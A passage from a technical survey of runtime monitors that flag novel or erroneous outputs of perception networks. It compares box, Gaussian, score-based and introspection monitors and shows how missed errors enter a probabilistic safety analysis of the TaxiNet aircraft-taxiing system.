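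They can also monitor several layers at once and accept an image only if every layer's monitor accepts it. On handwritten digits, each added layer produced more alarms, and most of the additional alarms were correct. The extra layers helped most when the network had been trained on only a few of the ten digits, while monitoring the last hidden layer alone was nearly enough when it had been trained on many.

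Henzinger and colleagues trained a network on some of a dataset's classes and used the remaining classes to test the detection of novel inputs. The network always mislabels an image from a class it was not trained on, so novelty and error nearly coincide in these tests, which is not true on a road.

On a laptop, the monitor checked 10,000 digit images across four layers in about 2 seconds, or 0.2 milliseconds per image. The on/off monitor took 17 seconds for a single layer, and the laptop's 8 gigabytes of memory were not enough to build one for a layer of 84 neurons. Cheng and colleagues had monitored only a quarter of the neurons in such a layer. Building the boxes took around 8 seconds, after nearly three minutes of clustering.

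Henzinger and colleagues also tried octagons, a more precise shape that adds diagonal limits on each pair of neurons to a box, so it can exclude some of the empty corners. But plain boxes on four layers detected more novel images than octagons on one layer, raised fewer false alarms, and took 2 seconds rather than 121.

A monitor's speed matters because a late alarm may be useless. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan give the example of a car that processes ten images a second and fails to detect an object ahead. The car keeps moving until the monitor reacts, and if the delay is too long, even full braking cannot prevent a collision. A check that takes a fraction of a millisecond can run on every frame.

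### Two propositions and a condition

Henzinger and colleagues state the monitor's guarantees as two propositions. Proposition 1 is the provable implication from the previous section: the monitor always accepts the network's prediction for any input used to build it. Like Cheng and colleagues, they build the boxes only from correctly classified images, because leaving out the misclassified ones improved detection in their experiments. A misclassified training image can still fall inside a box and be accepted, but the construction doesn't guarantee this.

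This safeguard is available only for a classifier, where every answer is right or wrong. A steering network outputs an offset in metres, so its designer would first have to decide how large an error should exclude a training image from the record.

Proposition 2 requires a converged abstraction, meaning that adding more images of known classes to the training data would never enlarge the boxes. The monitor then accepts every correct prediction, so an alarm proves that the input does not belong to the predicted class.

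This property would be valuable in an automated vehicle. Every alarm would signal a real error, so designers could choose a drastic fallback without causing needless stops. A false alarm can occur only if the abstraction has not converged, so developers who see one know to collect more data.

But nobody can observe convergence, because it is a claim about all images of a class, including those not yet taken. However many images have left the boxes unchanged, the next one might enlarge them. To simulate convergence, Henzinger and colleagues added the test images of the known classes to the monitor's training data. The false alarms disappeared, as Proposition 1 ensures, and the detection of novel classes often barely changed. The second result is more informative because it suggests that, at least on these benchmarks, boxes can grow to cover the known classes without also covering many images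 of unknown ones.

Convergence also reduces only false alarms, not missed errors. Additional training images can only raise the acceptance rate, so they can also make the monitor accept errors it previously detected. Even a fully converged monitor, which raises alarms only for wrong answers, may still accept some wrong answers.

### A test on a laboratory track

*Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, 2020) describes a monitor installed on a vehicle on a laboratory race track. The training data was good enough for the perception network, but tiny changes of light during the day produced activation patterns the monitor had not recorded, although nothing unusual had happened. Cheng considers a false-alarm rate of 1% unacceptable for automated driving. At ten images a second, that rate would mean 360 false alarms an hour.

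His solution is to record a range for each training image instead of a single point. The designer chooses a perturbation size, Δ, and where in the network to apply it, which can be the image itself or an early layer. Verification software then computes lower and upper limits on the value each monitored neuron could take if every number at that place changed by up to Δ. The simplest method carries intervals through the network layer by layer. If a neuron computes 2a − b, with a = 0.5, b = 0.3 and Δ = 0.1, then a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.2 and 0.4. The neuron's value, 0.7 without the perturbation, lies between 0.4 and 1.0.

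A box monitor then encloses these whole ranges. An on/off monitor records a one if the range is entirely positive, a zero if it contains no positive value, and a wildcard otherwise. The wildcards make the set larger but, like the enlargement by γ, add almost no overhead in a decision diagram.

Cheng proves as a lemma that if the monitor raises an alarm, no training image lies within Δ of the current one at the chosen place, so slightly perturbed training images never raise alarms. This guarantee is more meaningful than one based on Hamming distance because a designer can relate a change of a few grey levels to a real camera, whereas two flipped neurons have no obvious physical meaning.

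On the track, the network produced waypoints, the points the vehicle should drive through next. In the best case, the ordinary monitor raised false alarms on 0.62% of images from normal conditions. It raised alarms at a substantially higher rate in darkness, at a construction site and with ice on the track, none of which were in the training data. The robust construction reduced false alarms to 0.125% while keeping roughly the same detection rate.

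This is the closest the early work comes to a vehicle that steers by camera, and the result is encouraging, but Cheng calls the evaluation preliminary and does not publish the detection rates. At ten images a second, even a false-alarm rate of 0.125% means 45 false alarms an hour. He also found monitors that raised no false alarms, but they hardly ever raised any alarm. All the test scenes were visibly unusual, so the experiment does not measure how the monitor responds when the network misplaces a waypoint on an ordinary stretch of track.

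### Using the box in a proof

Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan describe an application that connects the monitor directly with formal verification. Engineers cut the network in two at the monitored layer and define a set of unsafe outputs. Verification software then searches the whole box for activation values that would make the rest of the network produce an unsafe output. If there are none, the engineers have proved this statement:

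accepted by the monitor ⇒ output not in the unsafe set

The proof is much easier than one about the full network because it covers only the layers after the cut. Unlike a proof about generated images, it also holds for any image whose activations lie inside the box, including one with a stain or repair that nobody anticipated. The monitor checks this condition on every frame, so the vehicle can detect when the proof applies.

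This has nearly the same form as the implication that the invented vehicle needs, which is that the error on every accepted frame is at most 0.2 metres. However, the unsafe set contains outputs, and an error is the difference between an output and the truth. Engineers could prove that the network never estimates an offset of more than 2 metres on an accepted frame, which would protect the controller from absurd inputs. But an estimate of 1.5 metres would still pass, whether or not the vehicle was really that far from the line.

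### Later variants

Several groups have changed the shape of the abstraction, the way the monitor decides, or the kind of network that it watches.

Wu, Falcone and Bensalem (2021), in *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes*, consider how tight the boxes should be. They divide the large box around a class into equal cells and count how many the smaller cluster boxes touch. In their example with five points and two clusters, the small boxes cover 7 of 25 cells, or 28%, so most of the large box is empty. They also build boxes from the images that the network misclassified. The monitor accepts a new image if it falls only into boxes built from correctly classified images, returns "uncertain" if it falls into boxes of both kinds, and rejects it otherwise.

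Wu and colleagues tested their monitors on handwritten digits mixed with pictures of clothing. The monitors raised few false alarms but accepted many images they should have rejected, which the researchers attribute to boxes that were still too coarse. Tighter boxes caught more of these images, but the boxes can only be shrunk so far, because a cluster with a single image no longer generalises.

*Gaussian-based runtime detection of out-of-distribution inputs for neural networks*, by Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues, drops the requirement that a box enclose every recorded value. For each neuron and class, the method calculates the mean and standard deviation of the recorded values and treats anything within two standard deviations of the mean as normal. This interval contains about 95% of the values if they follow a bell curve. A single extreme training image hardly changes the mean, though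 it can greatly widen a box that must enclose every value. The monitor raises an alarm if too few neurons have normal values for a new image.

The Gaussian monitor mostly matched or outperformed the boxes of Henzinger and colleagues when the voting threshold was set to give a similar level of false alarms, and it was clearly better on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Monitoring late layers worked best. On handwritten digits, a monitor on the network's fifth layer detected 44.6% of the novel images, one on the eighth layer detected 73.5%, and one combining the last four layers detected 80.0%.

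However, the monitor can now reject some of its own training images, so Proposition 1 no longer holds. The method also assumes that each neuron's values follow a bell curve. Hashemi and colleagues plotted the values of sample neurons and found that some fitted the curve well and others less so. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan recommend Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution but is much more conservative. Three standard deviations contain 99.7% of a bell curve, whereas Chebyshev's inequality guarantees only 89%. Guaranteeing 99.7% would take about 18 standard deviations, and a monitor with intervals that wide would rarely raise an alarm.

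Treating each neuron separately also has the same problem as the single box, because it accepts combinations of values that never occurred in training. The Mahalanobis distance accounts for correlations between neurons, and Hashemi and colleagues name it as a natural next step.

Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan report on a version of the on/off monitor for larger networks. It stores patterns in plain arrays instead of decision diagrams, so a graphics processor can compare the current pattern with all the stored ones in parallel. It also covers convolutional layers, which scan an image for local features, by reducing each feature's responses across the image to a single value.

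Object detectors need a further adaptation because they have to find and label several things in one image. Schotschneider and colleagues describe a box monitor from 2024 that reads the late-layer activations of the detector Faster R-CNN. It recognised out-of-distribution objects well in two driving datasets, KITTI and BDD100K, and added very little computation. But a monitor that checks each detected object cannot flag one that the detector misses completely. Processed on/off patterns have nevertheless improved the detection of missed objects in two-dimensional detectors, according to the review of earlier work in *TRIM* (2026), which presents a monitor for three-dimensional object detectors.

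### The method in 2026

The box method is still under development. In *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026) criticise the 2019 version for monitoring a single fully connected layer, clustering points in a space with too many dimensions, and being able only to accept or reject.

Their version scores each image by counting the monitored values outside the box. If the predicted class has several boxes, the score is the lowest count. With class B's box from the two-neuron example, an image with the values (0.05, 0.30) scores 1 because only the first value is outside its range, and an image with (0.2, 0.6) scores 2. The designer can trade false alarms against missed detections by changing the lowest score that triggers an alarm, without rebuilding the boxes.

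For convolutional layers, the method summarises each channel (the responses to one feature across the whole image) by its smallest value, its largest value and the share of positions where it is active. It clusters the training images by the share of active positions alone, and builds the boxes from all three summaries. In a fully connected network, it clusters them by the Hamming distance between their on/off patterns. The method combines the two original ideas, using on/off patterns to sort the training images and boxes to enclose their values.

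Yahiaoui and colleagues report that the method robustly separates familiar from unfamiliar images on standard image-classification benchmarks. Since 2018, a high score has indicated that an image is unlike the training data, which is exactly what the benchmarks test for.

Recent surveys treat such monitors as one component among several. According to *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), a runtime monitor for an autonomous system also has to cover the sensors, the context, the data flow and the network's outputs. Schotschneider and colleagues conclude that no single monitor can address all safety risks. They rate monitors of inner layers as the strongest group against out-of-distribution inputs. They rate them somewhat weaker against errors on ordinary images, but still ahead of monitors that read only the input or the output.

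### Limits that the developers state

Henzinger and colleagues state that their guarantee covers only points outside the boxes, which certainly do not belong to the recorded set. A point inside a box may belong to a different class, because the box keeps only the outer limits of the points and not their link to individual images. Henzinger and colleagues suggest running another novelty detector in parallel to catch novel inputs that fall inside a box. They tried adding a threshold on the network's confidence score, but it brought no clear improvement.

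They also distinguish novelty detection from failure prediction, the task of finding wrong answers that do not result from a novel input, and call the two tasks complementary. The silent errors on ordinary images that undermine a bounded-error proof belong to failure prediction. The box monitor therefore does not fail by its developers' goal of detecting novelty when it accepts such an error.

The explanation given for accepted errors is more debatable. The method assumes that late-layer activations are similar for inputs of the same class and different for inputs of different classes. In that case, the activations of a wrongly labelled image should lie far from the recorded points of the predicted class, and a monitor that accepts the image must have boxes that are too coarse, which tighter clusters would fix. This is plausible for an image that falls into an empty corner of a box. But if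 the activations of the shining tar seam lie among those of real centre lines, tightening the boxes cannot separate them. How often the activations of right and wrong answers overlap in this way is an empirical question.

Cheng and colleagues propose passing the monitor's warnings to the sensor fusion system, which combines the camera with other sensors, so that the vehicle can give less weight to a camera reading that lacks support in the training data. Hashemi and colleagues acknowledge that both their monitor and the box monitor sometimes have low detection rates or many false alarms, and that this is a problem for industrial use.

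Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan note that the methods they review generally come without guidance on which layer to monitor, or on how to treat the activation patterns of in-distribution inputs that the network gets wrong. They also see no rigorous procedure for designing and validating monitors. As an example of poor practice, they cite their own work, which tested a digit network only with images of clothing.

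They do describe one partial remedy, which selects neurons that are always on or always off for a class and sets limits on their values in a way that reduces the influence of wrong predictions in the training set. An image raises an alarm if too many of these neurons exceed their limits. Like the "incorrect" boxes of Wu and colleagues, this approach needs examples of the network's errors, and a well-trained network makes few errors on its own training data. The digit network that Wu and colleagues monitored misclassified about 144 of its 60,000 training images, or about 14 per class, and the traffic-sign network of Cheng and colleagues misclassified about eight of roughly 39,000 (both calculated from the reported accuracies).

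## The case for monitors trained and judged on errors

When Cheng and colleagues tuned their 2018 on/off monitor, they checked how many of its alarms fell on images the network had misclassified. Much of the later work instead tested whether a monitor could tell one dataset from another, such as digits from clothing. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that this test measures a stand-in for the real goal, which is to reject wrong answers before they reach the rest of the system. Novelty is a plausible stand-in because networks tend to do worse on inputs unlike their training data. But researchers can measure the goal directly by running the network on labelled test images and counting how many of its mistakes the monitor flags.

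### The scope of a network

Guérin and colleagues define the scope of a network as the set of inputs on which its answer is correct. If f(x) is the network's answer to input x and Ω(x) is the true answer, the scope is

D_f = { x : f(x) = Ω(x) }

A perfect monitor would raise an alarm on every input outside the scope and on none inside it. Nobody can build it, because it would need the true answer at run time, but researchers can use it as a fixed standard for comparing real monitors.

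The definition is for classifiers, but Guérin and colleagues write that it extends easily to other tasks. For the invented vehicle, an answer is correct if it is off by at most 0.2 metres, so the scope is the set of images with |f(x) − Ω(x)| ≤ 0.2. A perfect monitor for this scope would accept an image only if the error is at most 0.2 metres. The safety proof needs this guarantee, and a perfect novelty detector would not provide it.

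The scope depends on the particular network. Two networks trained on the same images make different mistakes, so they have different scopes, and retraining a network changes its scope. The target of novelty detection depends only on the training distribution, so a perfect novelty detector raises an alarm on every input from outside that distribution, even if the network handles the input well.

It is also hard to say where the training distribution ends. Guérin and colleagues brightened the CIFAR-10 test images in steps, and the network's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%. The images don't obviously leave the distribution at any step, so anyone who builds a test set of "unusual" images has to pick a cut-off. Judging whether the network's answer is right usually doesn't require one, although it can be unclear whether the most distorted images still show, for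 example, a dog.

### What a perfect novelty detector misses

Scope and training distribution can differ in two ways. Some unusual inputs lie inside the scope, and a novelty detector raises a false alarm on them, for example when a network gives the correct output for a road in lighting absent from its training data. Other inputs are familiar but outside the scope, and even a perfect novelty detector misses them because it flags only inputs from outside the training distribution. If TaxiNet's 11,108 representative images count as familiar, such a detector accepts all of them, including the 3,333 on which the network predicted the wrong heading class.

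How much this matters depends on how often novel inputs occur. Suppose that a classifier is wrong on 5% of familiar images and on every novel one, because no label on its list fits. A perfect novelty detector then has the following error recall:

| Share of novel images | Errors on novel images, per 10,000 | Errors on familiar images, per 10,000 | Error recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 5,000 | 250 | 95% |
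| 1 in 100 | 100 | 495 | 17% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 500 | 2% |

A benchmark that mixes two datasets in equal parts resembles the first row. Guérin and colleagues found that even on benchmark mixtures, a simulated perfect detector usually missed some errors. A vehicle on its everyday route is probably closer to the last row, so a detector that looks excellent in a publication can miss nearly every error on the road.

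The 5% in this example is not pessimistic. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) reports that the best classifier on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, is close to 91% accurate. It therefore gets about 9% of images wrong, even when they come from the same source as its training data.

### Reading doubt from the output scores

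Some monitors are designed to detect errors but are not trained on any. *DOCTOR* (Granese, Romanelli and colleagues, 2021) sums the squares of the scores that a classifier gives to all its labels. The sum, g, is near 1 if one label has nearly all the score, and it falls as the score spreads over several labels. The monitor raises an alarm if (1 − g)/g exceeds a threshold γ.

Suppose two images each have a highest score of 0.6. On the first, the scores are 0.6, 0.4 and 0, so g = 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52 and the ratio is 0.92. On the second, they are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so g = 0.44 and the ratio is 1.27. With γ = 1, the monitor accepts the first answer and rejects the second, whereas a monitor that uses only the highest score would treat both the same.

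Granese and colleagues also tried changing every pixel by a tiny amount, in the direction that raises the ratio, before computing the scores. This made right and wrong answers easier to separate. They then set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged 95% of the network's errors, and measured the false-alarm rate, the share of correct answers it also flagged. Two of the competing scores, the Mahalanobis distance and the energy score, came from novelty detection. The energy score combines the network's raw class scores into a single number.

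| Test images (network's accuracy) | DOCTOR, with pixel change | Highest score alone | Mahalanobis distance, better of two versions | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (95%) | 13.9% | 18.2% | 30.8% | 34.7% |
| SVHN, house numbers (96%) | 36.6% | 38.6% | 54.7% | 49.4% |
| CIFAR-100 (78%) | 35.7% | 40.5% | 66.7% | 65.4% |
| TinyImageNet (63%) | 43.3% | 45.8% | 82.3% | 63.7% |

On all four datasets, the novelty scores did worse than even the simple highest score. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the Mahalanobis distance, because Granese and colleagues computed it from the network's outputs, while its inventors apply it to inner layers. In a further test, they used the original form and added novel images to the errors that the monitors had to reject, but the Mahalanobis distance still flagged at least 90% of the correct answers. As novel images rose from a fifth to half of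 the inputs to be rejected, the energy score's false-alarm rate fell from 32% to 25%, while DOCTOR's stayed at about 14 to 15%. So the ranking of two monitors can depend on the share of novel images in the test.

All of these false-alarm rates would be too high for a car. At ten images a second, even a 13.9% rate means more than one false alarm per second on average.

DOCTOR also cannot detect confident errors, which matter most for a safety proof. If the network gives a wrong label a score of 0.98 and two others 0.01 each, the ratio is only 0.04, and the monitor accepts the answer. DOCTOR cannot be used on a network like TaxiNet, which outputs plain numbers without the scores that DOCTOR squares to compute its ratio.

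Granese and colleagues prove a limit that applies to any monitor, whatever it reads. They compare the distribution of inputs that the network gets right with the distribution of inputs that it gets wrong. The total variation distance V between the two is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. Then

share of errors missed + false-alarm rate ≥ 1 − V

If V is 0.8, a monitor with a false-alarm rate of 1% must miss at least 19% of the errors, however its developers train it. Nobody knows V for a network operating on real roads.

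### Disagreement between layers

Another sign of an error is that a network's layers support different answers. *DISSECTOR* (2020), by Huiyan Wang and colleagues, trains small additional models on the network's layers and flags inputs on which the layers are inconsistent with one another. It reached an average AUC of 0.8935. AUC, also called AUROC, is the chance that a monitor rates a randomly chosen bad case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The check added only 3.3 to 5.8 milliseconds of running time.

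*Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment* (Pinconschi, Abreu and colleagues, 2024) leaves DISSECTOR out of its replication study, partly because building the additional models by hand takes developers a long time. It instead includes SelfChecker, a 2021 monitor that uses the same sign without additional models. SelfChecker's developers had observed that a network often reaches the right answer in an inner layer, and that the final layer sometimes changes it to a wrong one.

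SelfChecker first estimates the density of the training images' activations for each layer and class. For a new image, it predicts a class from each layer, choosing the one whose training activations are densest around the image's own. If most of the selected layers give a different class from the network's prediction, the monitor raises an alarm and can suggest an alternative class. The developers select the layers by testing combinations on labelled validation images, so errors influence the design even though the density estimates come from the training set.

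On popular image datasets, SelfChecker flagged 60.56% of the wrong answers and 2.04% of the right ones. It therefore missed about two errors in five, and at ten images a second it would raise more than 700 false alarms an hour.

Such figures also call for some caution. Pinconschi and colleagues had difficulty reproducing SelfChecker's results with its published material, and more difficulty running it on other data. They found that SelfChecker and a rival tool use the same names for measures that their code computes differently. In response, they built a common framework for testing such monitors.

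### Storing the errors as well

According to Guérin and colleagues, developers usually build a monitor from all the training images, although Cheng and colleagues and Henzinger and colleagues left out those that the network got wrong. In *SENA* (2023), Ferreira, Guerin and colleagues used both the images that the network got right and those it got wrong, but kept them apart. To build the monitor for one class, say cars, they run all the training images of cars through the network and record the activations of the second-to-last layer. They sort the records into cars that the network recognised and cars that it labelled as something else. They keep only the most typical tenth of the recognised cars, which saves memory and removes outliers.

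They then compute the distances between the typical cars, and the distances from the typical cars to the misrecognised ones. The two groups usually overlap. The alarm threshold is the mean of the distances in the overlap plus one standard deviation. When the network labels a new image "car", the monitor averages the distances from the image's activations to those of the typical cars and raises an alarm if the average exceeds the threshold.

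The errors therefore contribute one number per class. If the network recognised every car in training, there are no errors to use, so the threshold becomes the largest distance between two typical cars, and SENA is then an ordinary familiarity monitor. The stored errors are also not quite the right ones, because they are cars that the network called something else, while in operation the car monitor has to catch other things that the network calls cars.

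In 38 tests, the SENA researchers compared their monitor with the box monitor of Henzinger and colleagues and with three monitors that read output scores. They counted an alarm as correct only if the network's answer was wrong. On novel classes, SENA and the box monitor tied for first, each with an average rank of 1.5 among the five methods. On altered images, such as blurred or rotated ones, the box monitor averaged 1.6 and SENA 2.5. On images that an attacker had manipulated, SENA averaged 1.2 and the box monitor 1.5. Using the errors to set a threshold brought no clear advantage overall. None of the 38 tests used familiar images alone, so the results do not show whether SENA is better at catching the errors that a novelty detector misses by construction.

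### A second network that predicts failures

The most direct approach is to train a second network to recognise the first one's failures. Researchers on automated driving call this introspection. Yatbaz, Dianati and colleagues, in *Introspection of 2D Object Detection using Processed Neural Activation Patterns*, applied it in 2023 to a detector that finds vehicles and people in camera images. They divided the labelled images into three parts and proceeded as follows:

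1. They trained the detector on the first part, 60% of the images.
2. They ran the detector on the second part, 20%, and scored its result on each image by mean average precision, a measure from 0 to 1 of how completely and accurately it found the objects. An image with a score below 0.5 counted as an error.
3. They saved the detector's inner activations for each of these images and trained a second network to predict from them whether the image was an error.
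4. They tested the second network on the remaining 20%.

Before step 3, they simplified the activations by setting the smallest ones to zero, a technique other researchers had developed for novelty detection. On BDD, a collection of 100,000 images from American roads, the second network missed 24.4% of the errors without this technique and 10.7% when they set the smallest 75% of the activations to zero. An earlier introspection method had missed 47.6%.

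On KITTI, a much smaller German collection, the version with the highest AUROC missed 49.0% of the errors, compared with 36.7% without the simplification and 34.0% for the earlier method. Yatbaz and colleagues attribute the difference between the collections to the small number of error images in KITTI, which has ten non-errors for every error. The results also depended on the settings. On BDD, removing 85% of the activations instead of 75% raised the share of missed errors from 10.7% to 35.2%.

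The paper does not report false-alarm rates, so the 10.7% is hard to judge. One version missed only 1% of the errors on KITTI, but its AUROC was 0.46, worse than guessing, so it was probably flagging nearly everything. The best versions had AUROCs of 0.81 on BDD and 0.84 on KITTI, which means they rated a randomly chosen error as more suspicious than a randomly chosen success 81% and 84% of the time.

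The choice of label matters as much as the choice of network. If a detector finds every car in an image but only one of two pedestrians, its mean average precision is about 0.75. Labelled by that score, the image counts as a success, and the second network learns to accept images like it. For the invented vehicle, the label should be whether the estimate was off by more than 0.2 metres. The activation check in the TaxiNet study also uses rules that a program extracted from answers labelled right or wrong.

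### Is novelty the right question?

Guérin and colleagues objected to novelty as a goal, and Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the usual methods do not detect it properly. Methods that read inner layers measure how far an input's activations lie from those seen in training. Methods that read output scores measure how unsure the network is about which label to choose. Neither is the same as testing whether the input comes from a different distribution.

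A classifier learns whatever separates its own classes, and training doesn't require it to learn more. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network that distinguished aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then showed it dogs. The activations for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. The network mislabels every dog, and a monitor that checks for familiar activations would accept most of them.

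One study tested whether a better distance measure could help by training a simple classifier on the activations of both familiar and novel images. Developers of a real monitor could not do this, because they do not know in advance which novelties will appear. For networks trained on ImageNet, even this classifier could not fully separate the two groups on the harder test sets. Separation improved slowly with network size. The largest network, trained on internet-scale image data, still had more than five percentage points of error that no method reading its activations could remove.

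Part of the remaining error came from neurons that carry no useful information about novelty. Li, Lu and colleagues kept only the most informative directions in the activations, which improved detection with the Mahalanobis distance by more than ten points on average. But the directions that worked best for one kind of novel image worsened detection of other kinds, so developers cannot choose them beforehand.

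These findings weaken the case for familiarity monitors even when the monitors are judged by their own goal of detecting unfamiliar inputs, and they do not depend on the older networks of 2018 and 2019. But they do not show that error detection is the better goal. Li, Lu and colleagues want researchers to develop methods that estimate how likely an input is to come from a different distribution. A perfect method of this kind would be a perfect novelty detector, which Guérin and colleagues regard as insufficient.

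The two positions lead to opposite verdicts on the same behaviour. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects and could correctly carry more than one label. Networks are less certain about these photographs, and Li, Lu and colleagues count this against monitors that read output scores, because the photographs are not novel. If the goal is to catch errors, this uncertainty is useful, because the network is more likely to mislabel an ambiguous photograph. Accepting novel images is bad under both goals. With thresholds that accepted 95% of the familiar images, monitors that read output scores also accepted over 60% of the novel ones, averaged over 14 networks and several test sets.

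If a vehicle's safety proof assumes bounded perception error, engineers should judge its monitor by how well it detects errors rather than novelty, because the proof's premise is about errors. This does not determine how they should build the monitor, and the objections to error-directed monitors mostly concern that question.

### Too few errors to learn from

Accurate networks, such as the digit and traffic-sign networks in the earlier studies, make few mistakes for a monitor to learn from. Pinconschi and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which ConfidNet, a second network that learns to estimate how far to trust the first, was ineffective when the training data contained very few misclassified images. Granese and colleagues cite the same scarcity of errors as their reason for designing DOCTOR without any training on them.

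One way to get more examples of errors is to collect them from images the detector has not trained on, as Yatbaz and colleagues did. The detector makes more mistakes on these images, and the mistakes are more like those it will make in operation. The drawback is that a fifth of the labelled images cannot be used to train the detector.

Errors also help in choosing and testing a monitor that does not learn from them. Guérin and colleagues stress that most methods developed for novelty detection can serve as error detectors without modification. In their tests, even leaving misclassified images out of a box monitor's record slightly raised its error recall.

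But testing a monitor also requires errors. If a monitor catches 90 of 100 errors, its estimated error recall is 0.9, plus or minus about 0.06. For a network that is wrong on one frame in 10,000, collecting 100 errors takes a million labelled images, or about 28 hours of driving at ten images a second. If the errors come in runs of five similar frames, collecting 100 separate runs takes about 140 hours. This is feasible, but halving the network's error rate doubles the driving time, and labelling the images requires an independent measurement of the vehicle's position.

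### New conditions and missing answers

An error predictor learns from past errors and may fail when conditions change. Pinconschi and colleagues note that monitors built from a network's training record apply mainly to inputs that follow the training distribution. Yatbaz and colleagues trained and tested on images from the same collection and left changes of domain to future work. An error predictor trained on dry-road failures may be no more reliable in snow than the detector it monitors.

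An alarm from an introspection network also means only that a second network, which can itself be wrong, has found a resemblance to earlier failures. A familiarity monitor's alarm is more definite, so engineers have a reason to keep this simpler check, and they can run both. The introspection network then covers familiar conditions, and the familiarity monitor warns when the vehicle leaves the conditions in which that network was trained. If the vehicle reacts to an alarm from either, its false-alarm rate is at most the sum of the two rates. Both can still miss the same error, such as a new kind of marking that produces ordinary activations.

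Novelty also matters when the model has no correct answer to give. A classifier that knows only cars and pedestrians cannot be right about a dog on the road, so the dog is outside its scope by definition, and a monitor judged on errors has to flag it. Guérin and colleagues recommend adding novel inputs to the test sets for error detection, which researchers rarely do. The definition of scope assumes that a true answer exists, however. The invented vehicle has no true offset on a road without a centre line, so its designers would have to decide separately to count every estimate there as an error.

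What the vehicle should do also depends on the kind of error. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues point out in their 2024 survey that after a novelty alarm the system should not count on getting a better answer from the network. Taking another picture, as the TaxiNet system does after a failed check, may help if the first picture caught a brief reflection, but not if the network has no label for the object. In that case the vehicle has to stop or use another sensor.

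## The case for counting missed errors inside the proof

Every monitor described so far misses some of the network's errors, but a bounded-error proof holds only if every error stays within the bound. Some researchers therefore allow for large errors in the proof. They measure how often wrong answers get past the monitor, include those frequencies in the model of the vehicle, and prove a statement such as "the probability of leaving the taxiway within 30 steps is at most 1%".

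A silent error then no longer voids the theorem, because the theorem allows for some. The theorem stops applying only if silent errors are more frequent than the engineers measured, or if they follow one another in a way the model rules out. The frequency is fairly easy to measure, but the sequence is harder to model and matters more, because a run of errors is much more dangerous than the same number of isolated ones.

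### From a table of mistakes to a probability

In their closed-loop analysis of TaxiNet, Păsăreanu and colleagues start from a confusion matrix, a table of how often a network gave each answer for each true class. Developers usually make one anyway when they test a network. This is the matrix for the aircraft's heading on the 11,108 representative images:

| True heading | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right |
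|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 |
| Left | 91 | 2,010 | 0 |
| Right | 744 | 211 | 1,017 |

Dividing each count by its row total gives a probability. When the aircraft points straight ahead, the estimate is "straight" with probability 0.675, "left" with probability 0.304 and "right" with probability 0.021. These probabilities replace the camera, the weather and the network in the model. Another matrix does the same for the aircraft's position, which this study divides into five classes from far left to far right. The size of these matrices doesn't depend on how many neurons the network has.

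The model treats the taxiing aircraft as a Markov chain, a system that moves among a finite number of states with probabilities that depend only on the current state. In each step, the model draws an estimate using the row for the true state, looks up the controller's command for that estimate, and moves the aircraft.

When an aircraft is in the centre and pointing straight, the network estimates "centre, pointing left" with probability 0.842 × 0.304, or about 0.256. The controller responds by turning right, which in the model leaves the aircraft one position further right and pointing right. If the network returns the same estimate again, which has probability 0.339 × 0.107, or about 0.036, the controller turns right once more and the heading exceeds 35 degrees, which counts as unsafe. This path has a probability of about 0.009, or 1 in 108 (calculated from the paper's transition probabilities).

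A probabilistic model checker is a program that adds up the probabilities of all the paths that end badly. Păsăreanu and colleagues used one named PRISM to calculate the probabilities of leaving the taxiway and of turning too far. With 30 steps, a calculation took less than a tenth of a second on a laptop.

### A guard built from past errors

Păsăreanu and colleagues then added the activation check, which they call a run-time guard. To build it, they ran TaxiNet on a separate set of 5,554 test images and labelled each answer as misbehaviour if it was off by more than 1 metre or more than 5 degrees. They then used a decision-tree program to search the values of 160 neurons in three late layers for conditions that picked out misbehaviour. One of the resulting rules, which sets eight limits on seven neurons, matched 755 of the images, and the network had misbehaved on all of them.

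The check uses only the rules that covered many images, and an image fails if it satisfies any of them. Of the 11,108 representative images, 1,983 failed. The network's average error on the other 9,125 was 1.07 metres and 6.39 degrees, down from 1.185 metres and 7.86 degrees.

The heading table shows how many mistakes still get through (the totals and error counts are calculated from the paper's tables):

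| True heading | All images | Wrong class | Images that pass the guard | Wrong class among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 7,035 | 2,287 | 5,538 | 1,513 |
| Left | 2,101 | 91 | 1,991 | 89 |
| Right | 1,972 | 955 | 1,596 | 588 |
| Total | 11,108 | 3,333 | 9,125 | 2,190 |

The guard catches only 34% of the wrong headings. It also rejects 840 of the 7,775 images with a correct heading, a false-alarm rate of 11%. Some of those rejections may be justified, because the rules also target position errors, which this table does not include.

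The guard's value varies a lot with the true heading. Among aircraft that point right, it removes 367 wrong answers and only 9 correct ones. Among those that point left, it removes 2 of the 91 errors and 108 correct answers, so the network is very slightly less accurate on the images that pass than it was on all of them. (The matching table for position has one row whose entries add up to 3,275 under a stated total of 3,185, so it does not support the same calculation.)

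A guard with an error recall of 34% still helps here, though it would be useless for a bounded-error proof. Păsăreanu and colleagues rebuild both matrices from the images that pass, put them into the chain, and get lower probabilities of leaving the taxiway and of turning too far. The remaining 2,190 wrong headings don't invalidate the calculation, because the new matrix includes them. Even a weak monitor can therefore measurably improve the result, which was not possible with either of the previous approaches.

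### What a misleading scene does to the assumptions

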